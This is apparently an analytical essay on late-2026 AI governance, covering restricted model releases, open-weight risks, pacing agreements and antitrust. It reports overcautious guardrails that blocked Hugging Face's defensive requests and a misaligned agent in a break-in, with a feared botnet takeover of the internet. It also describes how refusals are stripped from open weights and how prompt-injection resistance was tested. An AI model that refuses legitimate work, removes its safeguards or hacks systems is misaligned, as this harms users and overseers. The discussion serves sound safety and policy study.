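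A head start of four to six months is useful if defenders use it well. Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly, but someone then has to write and test each fix and persuade users to install it, and a hospital or factory may take longer than six months. Amodei counts the delay to Mythos from February, so defenders had already lost about two months of it when the first partners got the model. Anthropic needed some of that time for its own tests, but future restrictions would give more protection if defenders got access sooner.

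The problem also recurs with each new model, so an organisation that repaired everything Mythos Preview found in April has more to repair now. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. By November the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, though the tasks may have changed. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while the much stronger Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

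### Who gets the head start

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. That leaves out about 40 smaller participants, though the best-known ones did include some of the richest companies in the world. There was good reason to start with those companies, because a repair to Windows or Chrome protects everyone who uses it, while most other companies would mainly be protecting themselves.

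The reason for limiting access is weaker for specialised software. Google reported that Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in a program used by hospitals worldwide. The makers of such programs rarely have the money or contacts of a launch partner. JPMorganChase was the only bank at Glasswing's launch, so other banks had to wait for access. Anthropic has since let many security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation, which is fairer, though it still decides who qualifies.

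Some critics suspected that the restriction was mainly advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by announcing a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%. The publicity was valuable to Anthropic, which filed to go public less than two months later. But Anthropic gave up sales by waiting, and tests by Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute show that the model's advance in exploiting flaws was real. The sceptics had a stronger case about its ability to find flaws, which Anthropic had also called a leap.

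They were also right that few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about the model at first. Glasswing's partners published some unflattering results, and curl's maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But Anthropic chose the partners and gave them credits, which isn't the same as letting any critic test the model. It could easily have reserved a few places for independent researchers with no product to protect.

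Restricted release also gives a developer power over its competitors. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 is designed to give worse answers to people who want help building cutting-edge AI. This may slow down careless developers, but it also slows down careful ones, while Anthropic uses Claude for the same work. Customers cannot tell how much of the restriction is for safety and how much is to protect Anthropic's lead. An evaluator like METR could investigate this with access to the company's internal discussions.

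## Open weights and the safety of released models

Anthropic can refuse a customer's request, whether to prevent harm or to protect its lead, because Claude runs only on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. Meta built its AI strategy on open weights for three years, and most of the strongest open models now come from China. These releases also affect closed developers, because holding back a dangerous model prevents much less harm once someone publishes a similar one.

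### What publication changes

People often call models with open weights "open source", but the two are different. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, so others can see how it works and rebuild it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and hardly anyone can interpret. Rebuilding the model would also take the training code and detailed information about the training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

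A developer can't take back model weights after releasing them. It can publish a safer version, but people who have copies of the original don't have to switch. Open-source software has a milder form of this problem because most users want security fixes, while someone who downloaded a model to write malware wants to keep the less safe version.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove most of its safeguards. Filters and monitoring are separate programs on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. The model's refusals come from training, and further training can reverse them. In 2023, researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed nearly all the refusals from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

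Licences are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work.

### Meta's partial retreat from openness

Meta initially restricted access to its weights. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In March a Stanford team turned the smallest version into a chatbot for under $600. The leak is a good argument for the way Anthropic later shared Mythos, because Glasswing's partners could use the model without receiving its weights.

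Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed most companies to use the model commercially. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. That July, Meta released a version with 405 billion weights that came close to the best closed models. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg wrote that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that more people would examine open models for faults, and that large institutions with more computing power could keep small attackers in check. Meta also had a business reason, since it didn't want to depend on a competitor's models.

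Zuckerberg added that hostile states would probably steal closed weights anyway, so keeping them private would mostly put America's friends at a disadvantage. RAND also doubts that companies can keep out the most capable states, which supports his point about theft. But ordinary criminals can't break into a frontier laboratory, so open weights give them access they would otherwise lack.

Meta gradually became slower to release model weights. According to the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. RedMonk thinks the reasons for such delays across the industry have shifted from safety review to commercial judgement. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg suggested that Meta would be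 careful about what it chose to open, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder describes as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Outside developers could use it only through a private preview, so Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Anthropic's handling of Mythos can't explain Meta's decision to withhold the weights, because Anthropic announced Mythos only one day before Meta announced Muse Spark. Meta had also spent heavily on a new laboratory and needed a return on the money.

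Zuckerberg returned to the case for openness in August in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and proposes to give every person the ability to direct superintelligence. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

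The much larger Muse Spark Open followed in October. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each word fragment, so it can run on two expensive desktop computers.

| Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Open since August 2026 | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Open since October 2026 | Free for many developers; a business with over $20 million in yearly revenue needs Meta's agreement to sell access |
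| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not published at its September 2026 launch | Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| Muse Wonder, Meta's most advanced | Closed | Meta plans to keep it proprietary |

*Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* (Financial Express) reports the revenue limit. European law gives another reason to be careful with the word "open". Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

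Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it published the model's weights because it wants people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and because it believes open releases help safety research. But Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

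Meta's policy now resembles that of Google, which sells Gemini and gives away the smaller Gemma. The compromise is reasonable, but it doesn't fit Zuckerberg's argument very well, because if concentrated power is the greatest danger, the strongest model most needs sharing. Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

### Comparing a release with what attackers already have

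A model that can explain how a lock works is not much of a danger if every library has a book about locks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this point the basis of a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. An assessment has six steps:

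1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how serious it is without open models.
3. Examine how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

One case that Kapoor and colleagues considered was an attacker who uses an open model to find unknown flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, including programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes. Defenders ran the same tools on their own code and paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no good evidence that open models had given attackers much more than this, and defenders could use the models too. They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, assuming that defenders kept up. They reached the opposite conclusion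 about fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce and which were hard to defend against.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3 just before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, weakly protected organisations.

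The marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3 depends on what it is compared with. The automated tools of 2024 could not carry out such an attack at all, so compared with them K3 added a great deal. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier, which reached step 11. The strongest closed American models averaged 28.5 steps, so K3 did not raise the upper limit of what AI could do.

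A developer that always compares its model with the latest release can approve a long series of small increases in risk. Suppose companies publish any model that raises attackers' chances of success by less than 25% over the latest release, and each new model raises them by 20%. Every model passes, but after ten releases attackers are about six times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

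A fixed starting point prevents this, and Anthropic's 2023 policy had one, because it measured danger against a world without other companies' language models. But it can also lead a company to withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already free to download, which protects almost nobody. Marginal risk measures what one release adds well, but it is a poor guide to whether all the releases together have become too dangerous. Both need to be tracked, and Anthropic's current policy at least requires it to report the total risk.

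Comparisons with closed models are also flawed because the 28.5-step result came from versions with their outer safeguards switched off, while the public gets versions with filters and monitoring. An open model with the same ability would therefore add a lot to what an ordinary criminal can do, even if it did not beat the record.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, in two sizes of about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. OpenAI knew that people could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testing it only with those safeguards in place would have revealed little about the risks. Its researchers therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before anyone else did. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues,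 describes this work.

OpenAI researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and trained it further in two fields. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems relevant to making biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 and with the best open models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

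Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was slightly better than other open models on some tests, but on most tests an existing open model came close. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what people could do with open weights.

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was much better than asking whether the model refused bad requests. But OpenAI's staff could try only the attacks they thought of, with the tools of mid-2025, and the weights will remain available as tools improve. Like any measure of marginal risk, the comparison with other open models also depends on what other developers have already released. Part of the reason gpt-oss added so little risk was that Chinese developers had already published strong models, without publishing comparable worst-case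 tests.

Later assessments have mostly been less demanding. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported strong safeguards, but its announcement doesn't mention testing the model after hostile retraining. CAISI also tested Chinese models without removing their refusals, and it acknowledges that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

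Retraining a model to give answers it has learned to withhold is much easier than teaching it a subject it never studied. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from the same text after automated filters had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

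The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the dangerous topics, and equally well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Earlier protections for open models, applied after a model's main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much.

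The main negative finding was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in the question. A model with web search might look up the missing facts, so filtering protects best when the information is also hard to find. The models tested were also much smaller than frontier models, and a more capable one might work out some of what the filters had removed.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as large. It removed hacking-related data from both the text and the practice tasks used in training, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Filtering doubled the share of the test the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but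 left most of its hacking ability intact.

This result is weaker than the one for biology, and the subject probably explains much of the difference. A model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen, but much of its ability to break software can come from its ability to write software. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also still better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of hacking ability in open models but did not stop it.

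### How far behind the open models are

By one general measure, the leading open model was about three months behind the leading closed model on 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first public closed model to reach it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model appeared in the next 29 days.

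Other estimates use different tests and dates. Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla uses METR data to compare how long a task each kind of model can complete. CAISI puts many tests on a common scale. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for one Chinese model, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a stronger one. UK AISI has estimated the gap for hacking alone, as has Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

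| Ability | Open model | Distance behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
| General | Best available, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | Best available, to 1 September | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
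| General | GLM-5.2, in June | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2, in June | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. GLM-5.2 scored 86% as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known public test of software repair, but only 69% as high on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. The private test is the better guide because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

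It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But some of their rapid improvement probably comes from distillation, which helps a model approach the leader but not pass it. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026, so the gap hasn't shrunk steadily. However, UK AISI found that open models had moved closer to closed ones in hacking, where earlier open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

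Most people can't run the strongest open models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of Mozilla's index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. So a lone attacker with one machine is further behind than the headline gap suggests, though a criminal group could rent the hardware.

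### What government testers found

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of thirty hacking requests with an obviously malicious purpose, but none of ten technical tasks that involved writing working attacks on a browser component. Kimi K3 also attempted attacks despite its safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

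The same model did well on another kind of safety, resistance to hijacking. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. The model also withstood attacks designed specifically for it longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American models.

Publishing a model's weights does much less damage to its resistance to hijacking than to its refusals. The person running the model has no reason to remove resistance to hijacking, because it protects them, but may have strong reasons to remove refusals, which protect other people from them. A developer that reports "strong safeguards" for an open model should make clear which kind it means.

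### What open weights are good for

CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without Z.ai's cooperation. Kimi K3's weights weren't yet public, so CAISI had less freedom with it, and the two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Outsiders who want to study a closed model in depth need its developer's permission, as the long negotiations over embedded evaluators show.

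Safety researchers depend heavily on open models. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so others could study how filtering works. Even Anthropic, which doesn't publish Claude's weights, released tools in 2025 for tracing a model's internal steps and demonstrated them on open models from Google and Meta.

Open models can also help defenders. According to @IT's account of RedMonk's analysis, when OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked its requests. It used an open GLM model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital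 can.

Both have a point, and the answer probably depends on who is defending. A technology company with good engineers can start using an open model within hours, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers. The incident also supports the case for better vetting by closed developers, because Hugging Face might not have needed an unrestricted model if it had already had approved access to one with fewer filters.

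The argument about power is harder to test. Chinese open models have pushed American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). A customer with its own copy of a model also can't be cut off if the developer or a government changes its mind. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, while anyone who had downloaded GLM kept it. But few organisations can afford to run the largest open models, and fewer still can train one, so open weights spread the use of AI much more widely than control over what gets built next.

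### What closed companies can still withhold

Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a closed developer that withheld a dangerous model for two years would mostly lose sales. Open releases therefore limit how long a purely commercial company is likely to withhold a model, even if its leaders are careful.

Open-weight models also give closed companies an argument for releasing their own. Anthropic used this argument over the suspension of Fable 5, and the weaker models it cited included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which usually publishes its weights. This was a fair argument from marginal risk, since blocking one product does little good if a free one will do the same job.

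Open developers also compare their models with closed ones. Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to push hacking ability past the "absolute frontier", according to The Indian Express. If closed models count toward that frontier, each stronger model from Anthropic or OpenAI lets Moonshot release a stronger one too. If Anthropic sold a powerful model behind filters, Moonshot could publish one almost as powerful, with safeguards that users can remove, and stay within its stated limit. Anthropic could then relax its filters on the ground that the ability was already freely available. Each company would have added little at each step, but the public would end up with a powerful hacking tool and no filters.

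Competition from open models doesn't seem to have made the closed labs loosen their safeguards yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held models back or strengthened their filters in 2026, while open models were only months behind. One reason may be that customers still pay for closed models. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of model revenue on the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025. A company with that advantage can be somewhat cautious, but would find it harder if open models took its paying customers.

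Anthropic has few ways to influence open developers. It competes with Z.ai and Moonshot for some customers but probably for very few recruits, and Amodei considers recruits the main way to spread safe practice. Moonshot's decision to filter its training data is encouraging, but the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, and that proposal may have influenced Moonshot more than any competitor's example.

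Closed developers could instead ask governments to restrict open models. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, the White House threatened sanctions and suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among the first to sign, but Google and OpenAI signed the next day, and 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. Anthropic has long argued that open models lack adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking and biological weapons. It would also gain commercially if open models disappeared, though the test results give its argument a good deal of support.

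The rules so far apply mostly to closed models. The White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk cover certain closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web. If such a review delayed every closed release by a month and didn't delay open releases, a four-month gap between closed and open public releases would shrink to about three months. Defenders could still benefit overall if they could use the closed model during the review.

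## Agreements to slow down together

A review that delays only closed developers gives open ones time to catch up, and a company that slows down alone gives all its rivals that time. If every frontier developer slowed by the same amount, none would lose its place. In autumn 2026 the heads of several of these companies said they wanted something like this. By early December they had signed one voluntary pact, which did not limit the pace of development, and Anthropic had postponed one training run.

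### Pacing, pausing and delaying

Pacing slows gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety can keep up. A pause stops some work for a fixed time or until someone lifts it. A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers, but the developer can still use it internally to build the next one. A safety standard sets the tests a model has to pass or the safeguards it needs. It slows a company only if the company would otherwise have gone ahead sooner.

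In practice these agreements overlap. A demanding standard that applies before every training run will slow everyone down, and postponing one run is a small pause that helps control the overall pace of development. Rivals can check some agreements much more easily than others, because anyone can see that a model hasn't been released but few people outside a company know what it is training.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

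In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Amodei still thinks a slowdown "made little sense back then", because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

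That is a fair point about alignment research, but legislators and security teams didn't need a more capable model to start work. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

Amodei changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. The speedup came mainly from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents similarly misaligned to the one in the break-in, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment,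 they could greatly reduce the danger.

His essay of 12 September proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who can verify any later promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
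3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The second step is the core of pacing. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes one form it could take. If a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, for example, its developer would have to pass specified alignment tests before continuing. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training run they attempt, or their use of AI to improve AI.

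### Who supported the idea

Altman and Musk joined Amodei's call the same day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that they and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of it within hours. None of the three appears to have accepted a specific limit.

OpenAI was already moving toward a slowdown before Amodei's essay gave the idea a plan and a great deal of publicity. In August it slowed the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. On 11 September, a day before the essay, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, as relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had said much the same in June, when it wrote that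 it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter whose signatories wanted ways to verify a slowdown and the same rules for every company at the same time.

Meta and Nvidia were less interested. Zuckerberg preferred to rely on competition and liability. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so a limit on training would reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", as Basu reports. Both companies were happy to sign a document that left each developer in charge of its own safety.

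### The White House Accord

President Trump and the six companies signed that document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

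- Staff monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

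Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and Business Standard notes that it is not a law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

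The outside auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls are operating as the company intends. A developer that set out to monitor half of its internal AI agents, and did so reliably, could pass, even if it doubled its pace of development every year.

As in the two-company game, honest audits would help if the companies race only because they distrust each other. But a moral obligation probably won't stop a company that gains by racing while its rivals hold back.

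### What antitrust law allows

American companies that want to go further risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint slowdown is in form an agreement among competitors to hold back products.

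The risk depends heavily on how the companies arrange it. The table combines Felstead's analysis with that in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Each decides by itself to slow down, even under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They share technical warnings about flaws, misuse or incidents | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
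| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses at all of them | Doubtful, but easier to defend than a direct deal |
| They agree with one another when to stop training or releasing models | Possibly illegal whatever the reason |
| A law orders them all to stop at a certain danger level | Lawful, because they are obeying a statute |

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the arrangement with a shared auditor. Under their plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet a defined safety threshold. This is legally difficult because one company's failed test keeps another company's product off the market. Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause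 effective would also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement.

Safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people outside the market. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow a lenient federal policy.

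Antitrust officials have mostly replied that the companies don't need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law already permits legitimate safety work.

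They are probably right about sharing warnings, which resembles the exchange of cybersecurity information that the two agencies approved in 2014. But that policy covers technical threats, not agreements on how fast to develop a product. An invitation to a meeting gives a cautious lawyer little to rely on. Formal advice from the agencies often takes months, according to Just Security. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

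### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that offers a possible solution. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it mainly as a way to fight distillation by foreign adversaries, but the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes much further.

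The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance on certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

The risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of those outcomes substantially more likely. Amodei's limits on self-improving AI would therefore have a good chance of qualifying. A general agreement to slow down and give society time to think would be less likely to qualify.

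Companies claiming the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the action had any other purpose. This would be hard for companies that would also save money by training less. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the overall danger.

Some of the bill's drafting is loose, however. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but could proceed without its approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. The bill's explicit warning against price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies only to exchanging information, not to agreements to delay. A company that used such an agreement to fix prices would presumably fail the test of purpose anyway, but the warning could easily be extended to cover both.

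Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### The charge of forming a cartel

Critics see the request for an antitrust exemption as a bid to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit supply or fix prices so that all of them earn more. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Amodei described the waiver he wants as narrow, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS). But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one.

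The suspicion is reasonable because a safety agreement could be profitable. Suppose three companies each earn $60 billion a year and spend $30 billion of it training their next models. If one company stops training, it saves $30 billion but soon loses its customers. If all three stop together, each can keep selling its current model, and its profit before other costs doubles from $30 billion to $60 billion, whether or not the pause makes anyone safer.

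aicentral raises a subtler worry, that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has some experience of that problem, since the government shut off Fable 5 in June without explaining what was wrong with it.

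Any rule that slows leading developers will probably protect their position to some extent, so that alone isn't a reason to reject it. Much depends on whether the companies can keep the money and staff time they save. An agreement that made them spend those savings on safety, left prices alone, and ended when a public condition was met would work poorly as a cartel, while one with secret notice and no outside audit would work fairly well as one.

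### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic can slow down alone without an exemption, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had done so. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for the next Claude from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that staff could protect the weights better and work on the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

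Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is replacing some outside software with its own. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

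When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now also waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

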